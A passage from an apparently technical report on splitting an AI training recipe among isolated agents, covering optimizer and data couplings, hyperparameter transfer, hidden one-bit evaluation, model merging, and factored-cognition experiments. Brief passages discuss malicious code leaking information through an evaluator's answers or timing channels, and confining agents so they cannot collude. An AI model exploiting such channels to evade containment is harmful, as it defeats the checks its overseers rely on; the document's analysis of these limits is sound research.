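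Ignoring this coupling often reduces performance only slightly. On a model with 610 million weights, Bergsma and colleagues compared the conventional weight decay of 0.1 with a tuned value. At the best batch size, both gave a loss of 2.563. Tuning lowered the loss by 0.003 at twice that batch size and by 0.032 at 32 times that size. A company should judge coupling by how much performance it loses when an agent ignores another part, not by how far the best setting moves, because the best setting can move a long way while the old one still performs almost as well.

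### Training data and reinforcement learning

The data team may finish its work months before anyone can tell whether it was good. After pretraining, many developers add mid-training, which trains the model further on narrower and better data. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied these stages with small models and artificial word problems. The same arithmetic could appear in stories about different subjects, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one experiment, the pretraining data contained mostly one kind of story, and any examples of a second kind were simple. Every model then received the same RL data, with equal amounts of both kinds. When the second kind made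 up 0% or 0.1% of the relevant pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems of that kind. At 1%, RL worked well, even on problems with 20 arithmetic steps.

An RL agent that didn't know this percentage might conclude that its method was at fault. A very short sanitized summary, with only the fact that the second kind of story made up at least 1%, would have been enough.

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. Spending most of it on mid-training worked best for problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while spending most of it on RL worked best for much harder ones. The mid-training and RL teams therefore cannot set their compute budgets independently, and someone has to know what the company wants from the finished model.

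These models had only 100 million weights and saw nothing but artificial problems, but *PRISM* (2026) reports a similar effect in ordinary models. The researchers gave Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, one of two mid-training mixes and then the same RL. Its average scores on tests of code, mathematics and science form a real counterpart to the invented table:

| Mid-training data | Before RL | After RL |
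|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 21.33 | 25.90 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 21.07 | 28.76 |

A data agent that saw only the first column would have no reason to add the science data and might reject them. After RL, they add almost three points. The whole advantage comes from one science test, GPQA, where the score went from 21% to 34%, while mathematics got slightly worse. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored below that before RL, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format.

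Adding science to the RL data instead raised the GPQA score by only 1.7 points, compared with 11.0 for adding it to mid-training. Doing both raised it by 13.0, close to the sum of the separate gains, 12.6. The measured benefit of mid-training data depends heavily on whether RL follows, but in this case it did not depend much on which RL data was used. The data and RL agents could have improved their mixes separately, as long as the data agent saw scores from after RL.

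How well RL works also depends on the starting model. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that Qwen models responded much better to RL than Llama models, which tended to answer too early and repeat themselves. Extensive mid-training on reasoning made Llama a suitable starting point.

Some advantages from mid-training simply persist through RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra mid-training led one without it by 2.0 points on a test of fixing software bugs before RL, and by 2.6 points after 20 steps of RL. The comparison used only one run of each model, and 20 steps are too few to show whether mid-training would increase the gains from a longer RL run.

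Later training can also shrink the differences that earlier training produces. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gave models different mid-training and tested whether they followed a written charter or pursued profit. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, the models behaved very differently. After RL without written-out reasoning, the charter model and the control differed by only 8%. A data agent that judged its work by the fine-tuned models would greatly overestimate how much the mid-training mattered at a company that used this kind of RL.

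The agents may even disagree about what counts as an improvement. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested keeping some pretraining data in the mix during RL. This reduced the model's error on general text in all eight configurations but usually worsened its reasoning. A pretraining agent scored on general text and an RL agent scored on reasoning would therefore make opposite decisions about whether to keep the data.

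### Where the couplings suggest putting the boundaries

Ranking these couplings takes some judgement because the studies use different models and measures. The last column below is an inference about what a company would have to do.

| Choices | Coupling | Consequence for isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer and its learning rate and weight decay | Strong | Keep in one compartment |
| Batch size, learning rate and the optimizer's averaging period | Strong at small batch sizes | Keep in one compartment and report changes in hardware |
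| Architecture and learning rate | Usually unclear, occasionally severe | Let the architecture agent test several learning rates |
| Mid-training data and whether RL follows | Strong if the data supply a missing skill | Return scores from after RL to the data agent |
| Mid-training mix and RL mix | Roughly additive on GPQA | Separate work is possible |
| Decay of the learning rate and the division between model size and text | Weak | Separate work is possible |
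| Optimizer settings and the choice between similar web datasets | Weak | Separate work is possible |

The averaging period in the second row is AdamW's $\beta_2$, which controls how far back the optimizer averages the size of its updates. Porian and colleagues first left it at its usual value and got poor results with small batches. Clear trends in the best batch size and learning rate appeared only after they tuned $\beta_2$ as well.

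Merging compartments reduces secrecy by an amount that depends on which ones are merged. In the invented six-part recipe from the previous section, a combined optimizer and schedule compartment would hold about 19% of the logarithmic gain, still less than the data filter alone. Merging the data filter with post-training would put half of the gain in one compartment. It would be better to keep those two separate and do more RL runs, so that the data agent can see the final scores without seeing the post-training method.

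### What a tuned setting reveals

None of these studies covers secrecy, so the claims below about deducing a hidden part of the recipe from a tuned setting are inferences from their results.

Suppose an agent sees a batch size of 1 million tokens, a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.11. Rearranging the approximate formula for weight decay gives

$$ND \approx \left(\frac{B}{\eta\lambda}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{10^6}{0.002 \times 0.11}\right)^2 \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$$

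An agent can calculate from three ordinary settings that the run used about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. If it also sees the schedule, it can work out that the run used 20 billion tokens. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, so the agent can then calculate that the model has about 1 billion weights without seeing the architecture.

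A real estimate would be much rougher. The formula's constant comes from Bergsma and colleagues' models and would differ for an unpublished architecture. A 10% error in the weight decay changes the estimated computation by about 20%. The company may also have chosen the batch size to finish training sooner rather than to minimise the loss. Or it may have left the weight decay at 0.1 because that is the usual setting, in which case the value reveals very little.

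Other settings give hints about techniques:

- A weight decay of 0.6 suggests that the optimizer is not AdamW.
- A preference for Soap over Muon suggests a lot of text for each weight.
- An unusually low learning rate may mean that the software does not shuffle the training text fully. Wen and colleagues found this in the code behind one published optimizer, where it had lowered the best learning rate for AdamW.

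Results can also give an agent clues about parts of the recipe it hasn't seen. For example, if a short course of RL on mathematics and code sharply improves a model's science scores, an RL agent might guess that the data team added science data to mid-training.

Such clues narrow a thief's search without giving away the technique. If the company picked a setting from eight candidates, learning its value gives the thief at most three bits of information, and many different recipes could share that value. Knowing a model's size also helps a thief much less than knowing the idea that makes the model efficient. The danger is greater if the thief already has most of the recipe and can use the settings to check guesses about the rest.

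The company can move some settings away from their best values with little effect on the loss. In Bergsma and colleagues' model with 610 million weights, moving the batch size $B$ anywhere in a fourfold range around the best value raised the loss by at most 0.010 at the batch sizes they tested, with the weight decay $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1. A fourfold uncertainty in $B$ becomes a sixteenfold uncertainty in the estimate of $ND$. The company would have to leave the weight decay unchanged, because retuning it to match would make $\lambda$ rise and fall with $B$, and the original estimate would be possible again.

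Giving agents approximate values works only where the loss is fairly flat around the best value. If a small change in the learning rate ruins an optimizer's advantage, the company has to give its agents nearly the true value, from which they can infer the most about the parts of the recipe it was chosen to suit.

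## Methods that let parts of a recipe be developed separately

Some couplings between parts of a recipe follow rules that a company can work out once and build into its software. If the best learning rate falls in a known way as a model gets wider, an agent can tune the rate on a small model without seeing the large one. AI developers invented such methods mainly to save computation rather than to keep secrets, so their published tests measure how good the resulting models are. What an agent could learn about the hidden parts must mostly be inferred.

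### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

A proxy run is a small training run used to predict the result of a large one. In an ordinary network, proxy runs give the wrong learning rate because the best rate changes with the network's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192, and the best rate changed by about a factor of ten. The widest network performed very badly when trained at the narrow network's best rate.

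Each output of a hidden layer is a sum over $n$ inputs. At every step, the Adam optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If those changes all push the output in the same direction, one step moves it by an amount proportional to $n\eta$. A layer twice as wide therefore needs half the rate:

$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}$$

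The embedding layer's learning rate stays the same as the model gets wider, because the layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't sum across the width. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of such rules for the starting weights and learning rate of every kind of layer.

In a divided company, the settings agent would submit several learning rates and an identifier for the architecture. The assembly program would build a narrow version of the model, train it once at each rate and return the losses. The agent would pick the best rate, and the program would convert it for the full-size model. The agent would need to know the optimizer well, but it would not have to read the architecture or know how large the final model is.

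In its largest test, *Tensor Programs V* tuned settings on a proxy with about 40 million weights and copied them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining, and the model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The comparison is flawed because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and the μP model needed more precise arithmetic to avoid breaking down. The smaller tests on translation and on the language model BERT provide better evidence. In those tests, copying settings without μP made training diverge.

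*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the method on a much larger model at the Korean company Kakao. The model had 155 billion weights, 17 billion of them active for any one token, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. The proxy was a quarter as wide, and five proxy runs of about 500 billion tokens each together used about 1% as much compute as the final run. The best rate also falls as the amount of text grows, so the team fitted a line to the best rates between 255 and 502 billion tokens and extended it twentyfold.

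The final run had no sudden jumps in loss, and the model scored well against others of similar size. These results show that the predicted rate was good enough, but not that it was the best, since nobody could afford to train the large model at several rates. The line's close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all its points come from the same five runs.

### What can go wrong with the transfer

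Whoever writes the conversion rules needs to know the architecture. Kim and colleagues had to sort the model's weights by which of their dimensions would grow. They also kept the number of layers fixed, because transfer to deeper models is unreliable. If the architecture agent invents a new kind of layer, someone who understands both the layer and the optimizer has to extend the rules before the settings agent can continue.

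Weight decay can also break the transfer. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay keeps the updates in proportion, as long as it rises as the learning rate falls. For a model four times as wide, the learning rate for the hidden layers drops to a quarter and the weight decay must quadruple. If another compartment controlled weight decay and left it at its usual value, the learning rate from the proxy would probably be wrong for the large model, even though both agents had done their jobs correctly.

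*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the standard approach. With the AdamW optimizer, nearly all of μP's benefit came from giving the embedding layer a higher learning rate. If that holds generally, the architecture team may need to pass on only one special rule, for the embedding layer's learning rate.

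Kalra and Barkeshli also propose measuring whether an error in the learning rate harms performance more or less as the model grows. A company could use this to decide how precise a proxy's answer has to be. In their tests, weight decay made the results of larger runs easier to predict, but it also made learning-rate errors more harmful when the amount of text grew along with the model.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, got better results without μP. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, and fitted a formula for the best rate:

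$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-0.22} D^{-0.35}$$

For a model with a given number of weights $N$, doubling the training text $D$ lowers the best rate by about 22%. In training runs with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, the formula did better than μP at both sizes. After a final stage of training, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with μP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

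Giving the embedding layer its own learning rate made no noticeable difference in these experiments, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. Zhou and colleagues think newer architectures have removed much of the need for μP. When they removed QK-Norm, the rescaling step in attention, from their models, the instability that μP was designed to prevent came back. So an agent that saw only an identifier for the architecture could not tell which of the two methods to use, though one sentence from the architecture team would give it enough information to choose.

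Tests on small models also may not show that the transfer will fail at larger sizes. In an example in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best learning rate under μP settled near 0.1 as the network grew, then jumped at a width of 8,192. Giving the two layers different rates largely fixed the problem, but an agent that had tested only narrower networks would not have discovered it. The theory doesn't rule out such cases in language models, since *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers only linear networks, which are much simpler.

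### Holding the recipe fixed while the data change

The data team can work separately if everyone agrees to judge its datasets with the same training recipe. In DataComp-LM, a public benchmark from 2024, participants start from a common pool of web text and choose what to keep. The benchmark fixes the architecture, training code and settings for each model size, and scores the trained models on the same tests. Any difference in the scores should therefore come from the data, apart from random variation between runs.

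The recipe in DataComp-LM is public, but the data agent doesn't need to read it. A company could use the same procedure and refer to its secret recipe only by identifiers. The agent would submit a filter, receive scores, and learn only which kinds of text suit the recipe.

The data agent also has to assume that a dataset that performs better in a small run will perform better in a large one. DataDecide, a 2025 project led by the Allen Institute for AI, tested this by training models of many sizes on the same collection of datasets and counting how often the small models' results identified the better of two datasets. They usually did, but not always. Even if small runs are wrong only one time in five, an agent that relies on them for ten choices will make about two mistakes without knowing which choices were wrong.

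Developers also use proxies to choose the proportions of a data mixture. *αTransfer* (2026) mentions DoReMi, which used a model with 280 million weights to set the mixture for one with 8 billion.

A strict filter can look better in a short proxy run than it would in the final run. If the filter keeps only the best 10 billion tokens from the pool, a proxy run of 5 billion tokens doesn't repeat any text, so the strict filter does better than a looser one. A final run of 1 trillion tokens would have to repeat the text 100 times, and the looser filter would almost certainly do better. The data agent can avoid choosing too strict a filter if it knows roughly how long the final run will be, which a sanitized summary can easily include.

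The fixed recipe can also lead researchers to choose the wrong data. In the PRISM experiments, the science data looked useless until after reinforcement learning, so researchers using a benchmark that stopped before that stage would have rejected them. Whoever sets the recipe for the comparison therefore has to know how the company will train the finished model.

### Returning only a result

Hidden evaluation extends the same idea to other parts of the recipe. An agent submits a change, a program runs it where the agent cannot see it, and the agent receives only a result. The smallest useful result is one bit, "improved" or "not improved".

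Alongside their experiment on short descriptions of a strategy, Bertran and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback for the exploring agent. In one version, the agent received a numerical score for each model it submitted. In the other, it learned only whether the model had beaten its best one so far. The team ran each version three times on each of the eight tasks. On data the agents never saw, those with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those with full scores on every task. The team suggests that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up without exact numbers.

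One-bit feedback also limits leaks very well. The team capped a run at 50 submissions and seven improvements for its statistical guarantees. These caps allow about 16 million patterns of answers, or 24 bits of information, compared with 13,000 bits for the report with unrounded losses. Malicious code that found another compartment's technique inside a test job could send out little more than one token through the evaluator's answers, though it might use other channels, such as how long the job takes.

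But the experiment hid the test data, not the recipe. The agents could read the training data and all the training code, and they ran the training themselves. They could have set aside some of the training data and scored their own models on it, so the evaluator's single bit may not have been their only feedback. An agent working on one part of a secret recipe would have much less information, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would do.

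The set-up resembles autoresearch, a project that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. In both, an agent edits a single training file, runs it and keeps the changes that improve the score, while the file that prepares the data stays read-only. The agent can still read the data file, and the file it edits contains the architecture, the optimizer and the schedule, which are three of the six compartments.

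Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, hides more. Its users supply the data and write the training loop, and they call a few functions to compute updates, apply them and sample text from the model. The company's servers spread the work over the chips, so users can develop a post-training method without seeing the systems code. Users do know which model they are training, and Tinker offers models whose architecture is already public. A company could put a secret model behind a similar interface, although its agents could still learn something about the model from the losses and the sampled text.

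Tests of agents that improve training data suggest that scores alone are a rather poor guide. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) examined 23 cases in which an agent kept working after reaching its best score. The agent's last attempt scored below that peak in 18 cases and equalled it in the other five. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the median gain over the first attempt was four points. A company can keep the best version, so the later attempts waste computation but don't make the model worse. Still, the agents evidently learned little from each result about what to try next.

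*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) compared agents that saw only scores and basic facts about each run with agents that could examine the raw evidence. Access to the raw evidence improved both measures the agents were optimising. On held-out tests, the models produced with raw evidence solved more problems at least once in several attempts, but a smaller share of all their attempts succeeded. The score-only version also lacked the helper agents that analysed and summarised results, so the differences may not be due to the evidence itself.

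One-bit feedback is least useful when two changes work only in combination. In the invented example from the previous section, the architecture agent would receive "not improved" for the new design, the same result it would get if the model had failed completely.

The evaluator can test each submission at several learning rates and report the best result. In the example, it would find that the new design outperforms the old one at the high rate and return "improved", without the architecture agent having to read the schedule. Testing three rates triples the compute needed for each submission. The method also works only for couplings that someone has anticipated, because someone has to specify which settings the evaluator varies.

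### Training modules separately and merging them

Separate teams can also each train their own copy of a model and combine the copies afterwards. Suppose every team starts from the same base weights $\theta_0$, and team $i$ trains on its own data to get the weights $\theta_i$. The simplest merge adds up a share of each team's changes:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

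The coefficient $\alpha_i$ sets how much team $i$'s work contributes to the merged model. No team has to see another team's data, and whoever merges the models needs only the weights and some test scores.

To make its Command A model in 2025, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, trained separate experts in subjects such as code, mathematics and safety, merged them, and then trained the merged model further. Cohere reported that merging preserved most of the experts' abilities. This comparison is with the separate experts, so it doesn't show how well a single model trained on everything together would have done.

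Changes can cancel out in a merge. If the code team raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.70 and the mathematics team lowers it to 0.30, merging with equal coefficients returns it to 0.50, and both teams' work on that weight is lost. A company therefore has to search for good coefficients, which takes a lot of compute with large models. *αTransfer* reports that coefficients found on a small model also work on larger models in the same family. An agent could then choose the coefficients without handling the full-size experts, provided that every team also trained a small expert.

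FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, avoids the cancelling by keeping the modules separate. It is a mixture of experts in which each data owner trains one expert on private data alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model, which keeps the experts compatible even though the owners never train them together. The owners hand over their experts instead of their data, and anyone running the model can remove an expert later. According to its developers, the combined model did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

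This result suggests that separate training need not be much worse than joint training. But all the experts build on a public model already trained in the usual way, so only the later training was divided. A module is also hard to improve if its value depends on another team's data, because the team that trains it cannot see the benefit until someone combines the modules and tests the result.

Merging hides data much better than it hides architecture. Averaging weights works only if every copy has the same shape, and FlexOlmo's experts have to fit the shared model. Each team therefore receives the architecture, unless it trains through a service like Tinker. The finished weights may reveal something about the data they were trained on, so the person who merges them is worth protecting too.

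### Which parts the methods cover

The coverage in this table is a judgement, since nobody has tested these methods on a recipe divided into six compartments.

| Method | Parts it can separate | What the worker still learns | What the interface designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter transfer | Schedule and settings, from the architecture's full-size version | The optimizer and the losses of small models | The layers, the optimizer and its weight decay |
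| Fixed-recipe comparison | Data filter, from everything else | Which data suit the hidden recipe | The whole training process and the length of the final run |
| Hidden evaluation | Data filter, post-training and some architecture changes | Whether each change helped | Which tests matter and which settings to vary |
| Training service | Post-training, from systems | Losses, samples and often the model's identity | The systems code and what users will need |
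| Merged modules | Data and post-training, divided by subject | The shared base model | The architecture and how the experts will combine |

The data filter is the easiest part to develop separately, which is useful if it is also one of the most valuable. Post-training is the next easiest. None of the methods does much to separate the architecture, the optimizer and the systems code from one another. Hyperparameter transfer comes closest, but it only passes a few numbers between architecture and optimizer work, and does not help anyone invent a new optimizer for an architecture they cannot see.

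Every interface also needs a designer who understands both sides of it. The designer may have to read several compartments to write the conversion rules or choose the fixed recipe, but agents can then use the interface thousands of times without seeing what the designer saw. A company could give this job to a few trusted people if the recipe changes slowly. If agents keep inventing new layers and optimizers, the designer will have to keep rewriting the rules and will need regular access to most of the recipe.

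## Experiments on how far intellectual work can be divided

An agent confined to one compartment has to work on a problem without seeing all of it. Since 2018, researchers have tested how well people, and later language models, can do this. Most wanted to make AI systems easier to supervise or to get more work out of the models they had, and were not interested in secrecy.

### Factored cognition

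Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can solve hard intellectual problems by splitting them into small tasks for workers who lack the wider context. Ought, a nonprofit that worked on AI safety, introduced the term and ran most of the early experiments. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of estimating how many cells an adult frog of a certain species has. One worker could estimate the volume of the frog and another the volume of a frog cell. A third could divide the first number by the second without knowing that either was about frogs.

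Interest in the hypothesis came largely from iterated distillation and amplification, a training method that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed. It starts with a system that answers simple questions much as a trustworthy person would after a few minutes' thought. One copy of the system then splits a harder question into parts, and other copies answer them. Developers train a new system to give the group's answer directly, then repeat the process with copies of the new system. If hard problems cannot be split this way, the method will produce weaker systems than ordinary training does, and companies will have little reason to use it.

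*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) calls a small task self-contained if someone could solve it without knowing the larger task. Someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem would not need to know that the problem was about physics. This is much stricter than ordinary teamwork, where everyone knows the team's goal, and it is close to what dividing a training recipe requires.

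### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took part in Ought's relay experiment. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared set of notes and code, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

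The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person. But the time was spread unevenly, and 15 problems had chains of five players or fewer. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours and probably failed because of one wrong line of code. The program was too complicated for anyone to understand it and find the mistake in ten minutes.

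One participant described the good and bad turns in a comment on the post. For a problem about prime numbers, the next step in the notes was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the participant could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Other problems came with ten pages of notes, which could take the whole turn to read. Finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

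Goldhaber and Evans had not rigorously compared relay programming with solo work, so they concluded only that it is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

The players had little time, but they were allowed to read everything. An AI agent can read ten pages in seconds, so it would have done better in most of these turns. Reading speed would not help an agent that lacked permission to open the pages.

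### Judges who could not read the review

Ought's other early experiments asked people to break a task into parts, hand out the parts and combine the answers. Tasks complex enough to be interesting needed enormous trees of subtasks. In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which people divide the work of checking an answer instead of the work of producing it. Checking is often easier, as with a completed Sudoku.

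In the 2019 version, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honestly and the other to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and another judge chose between those answers in the same way. The only guarantee was that quotations from the review were accurate.

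These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of splitting questions by playing. It concluded instead that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to concentrate on working out strategies. It also acknowledged that it had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably.

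Ought (2020) reports a simpler experiment. Its staff wrote true and false claims about film reviews and built a short argument for each, with supporting quotes from the review and other quotes meant to undermine it. Each participant was supposed to judge only one step of an argument. The group accepted a claim only if its combined judgment was that every step was probably valid. Ought analysed 49 claims and collected 2,722 judgments.

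Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) reports that participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments two levels deep, averaging about four steps, factored evaluation classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and two other rules it reports gave 59% and 55%. Wei Dai, commenting on the update, considered the experiments not very conclusive and could find no later results.

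The mistakes are more useful than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotes seemed to support this by calling the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear (one of the activists was a college graduate), but they were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. A sanitized summary could fail for the same reason when what the other compartment needs to know comes from many results together.

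Ought also had trouble keeping its participants ignorant, because it had so few that many of them judged several steps of the same argument. It asked them to report when seeing other steps might have influenced a judgment, and it excluded those judgments. Using a new agent instance for each step would avoid this problem.

### Early experiments with language models

By 2019, Ought was also trying to automate the splitting. It trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to break up questions such as "What role does the actress who played Martha Alston have in *Finding Nemo*?" The program searched Google for each part and combined the answers. It correctly answered about 30% of the questions in its dataset.

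In 2021, OpenAI researchers divided up the task of summarising whole novels with a version of GPT-3. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could therefore check a step without reading the novel. The summaries were usually sensible but tended to read like a list of events. Because a section from the middle of a novel is hard to understand alone, the model also received summaries of what came before it, so the subtasks were not fully isolated.

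In Ought's 2023 method of iterated decomposition, a human developer decided how to divide the work. The developer ran a program made up of many small calls to a language model, looked for the step that had gone wrong, and divided or rewrote it. Ought applied this method to questions about scientific papers, such as what placebo a medical trial had used, and the revised programs were more accurate than less divided ones. The developer could inspect every step, which a company could not allow if the steps belonged to different compartments.

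### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

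MAKER treated each move as a separate task for GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each call gave the model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position. The program repeated the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model tended to produce these when its reasoning had gone wrong.

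Suppose each call is right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and all the wrong answers to a step agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. If the winning answer needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P = \left[1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}$$

For $p = 0.999$ and $k=1$, which means trusting the first answer, the chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero. With $k=3$ it is about 99.9%. The steps have to be small for this to work. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and the compute needed for voting would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

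The errors were not completely independent. A few positions confused the model repeatedly for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER divided its work into a million tiny tasks, but this is weaker evidence for secrecy than it may seem, because every call received the complete strategy. The calls left out the history of the puzzle, which the model did not need. If the strategy were the company's secret, an attacker could have learned it from any one call.

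Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (working out how to solve a problem) from execution (following the plan), and they tested only execution. They fixed the strategy and the definition of a step before the run began. In a preliminary version, agents also proposed ways to split the problem and voted on them, with promising results on multiplying long numbers. They argue that agents with such narrow tasks would be easier to contain and less able to collude. This is plausible for work that can be divided so finely, but they leave open which important problems can be.

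### Reading more text than one model can hold

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) handled texts of up to 11 million tokens by dividing the work. Their program stores the text outside the main model's context and at first gives the model only basic facts, such as the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send them to helper models, and it combines their answers.

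They also tested a version that could search the stored text but had no helpers, so the benefit of dividing the reading can be separated from the benefit of searching. The main model was GPT-5 and the helpers were GPT-5 mini:

| Task | GPT-5 given the text directly | Stored text, no helpers | Stored text, with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
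| Questions that depend on almost every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Questions that depend on pairs of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

(The 1,000 documents did not fit in GPT-5's context at all.)

On the first two tasks, searching produced nearly all the improvement, and the helpers added only three or four points. They added 20 and 14 points on the other two, which require many small, similar judgments. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, helpers reduced the score on the code repository from 66 to 56.

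The main model's limited view saves space in its context but doesn't restrict what it can read, because it can open any part of the text at any time. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the running instance can read only its own subproblem and returns only the answer. Even there, another instance has to read the larger problem to write the subproblem.

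### Several agents on one task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one structure, agents worked without exchanging messages, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In another, a coordinating agent assigned the work and combined the results. The last two columns compare each team's score with a single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

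| Task | Single agent's score | Isolated agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis gained most because it divides naturally. One agent could read the news and regulatory announcements, another the company's official filings, and a third could study its operations. A single agent went through these sources one after another and examined none of them in much depth.

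The Minecraft tasks required agents to craft objects, such as a stone wall, in the right order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs did not need their own agents, since looking up a recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

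Part of this loss comes from the limited budget. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had fewer steps, and messages used up some of what remained. A company that cared enough about secrecy could give its divided agents more computation, which would reduce this part of the loss but would not help an agent that lacked a fact it needed.

Kim and colleagues also report that isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. These factors use the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often the agents failed. Isolated teams failed on 63% of tasks overall, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents.

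Extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, dividing a given task will become less attractive as models improve. But the threshold is only a rough guide. A single agent scored well below it on command-line tasks, yet adding a coordinator still lowered performance by 19%. The Minecraft tasks were both above the threshold and strictly sequential, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The software and command-line tests also used only 20 problems per combination, too few to draw much from the small differences.

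Teams with a coordinator used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, when agents developed applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This measures token use, not the quality of the applications, so it doesn't establish the best size for a research team.

### Which kinds of work divide well

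The experiments used different workers and measures, so this grouping is approximate:

| Kind of work | Main evidence | Result of dividing it | What the workers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Towers of Hanoi | Over a million correct moves, with voting | The whole strategy and the current position |
| Parallel search | Financial analysis, web research, long texts | Large gains on some tasks and little or none on others | Usually the same sources as a single worker |
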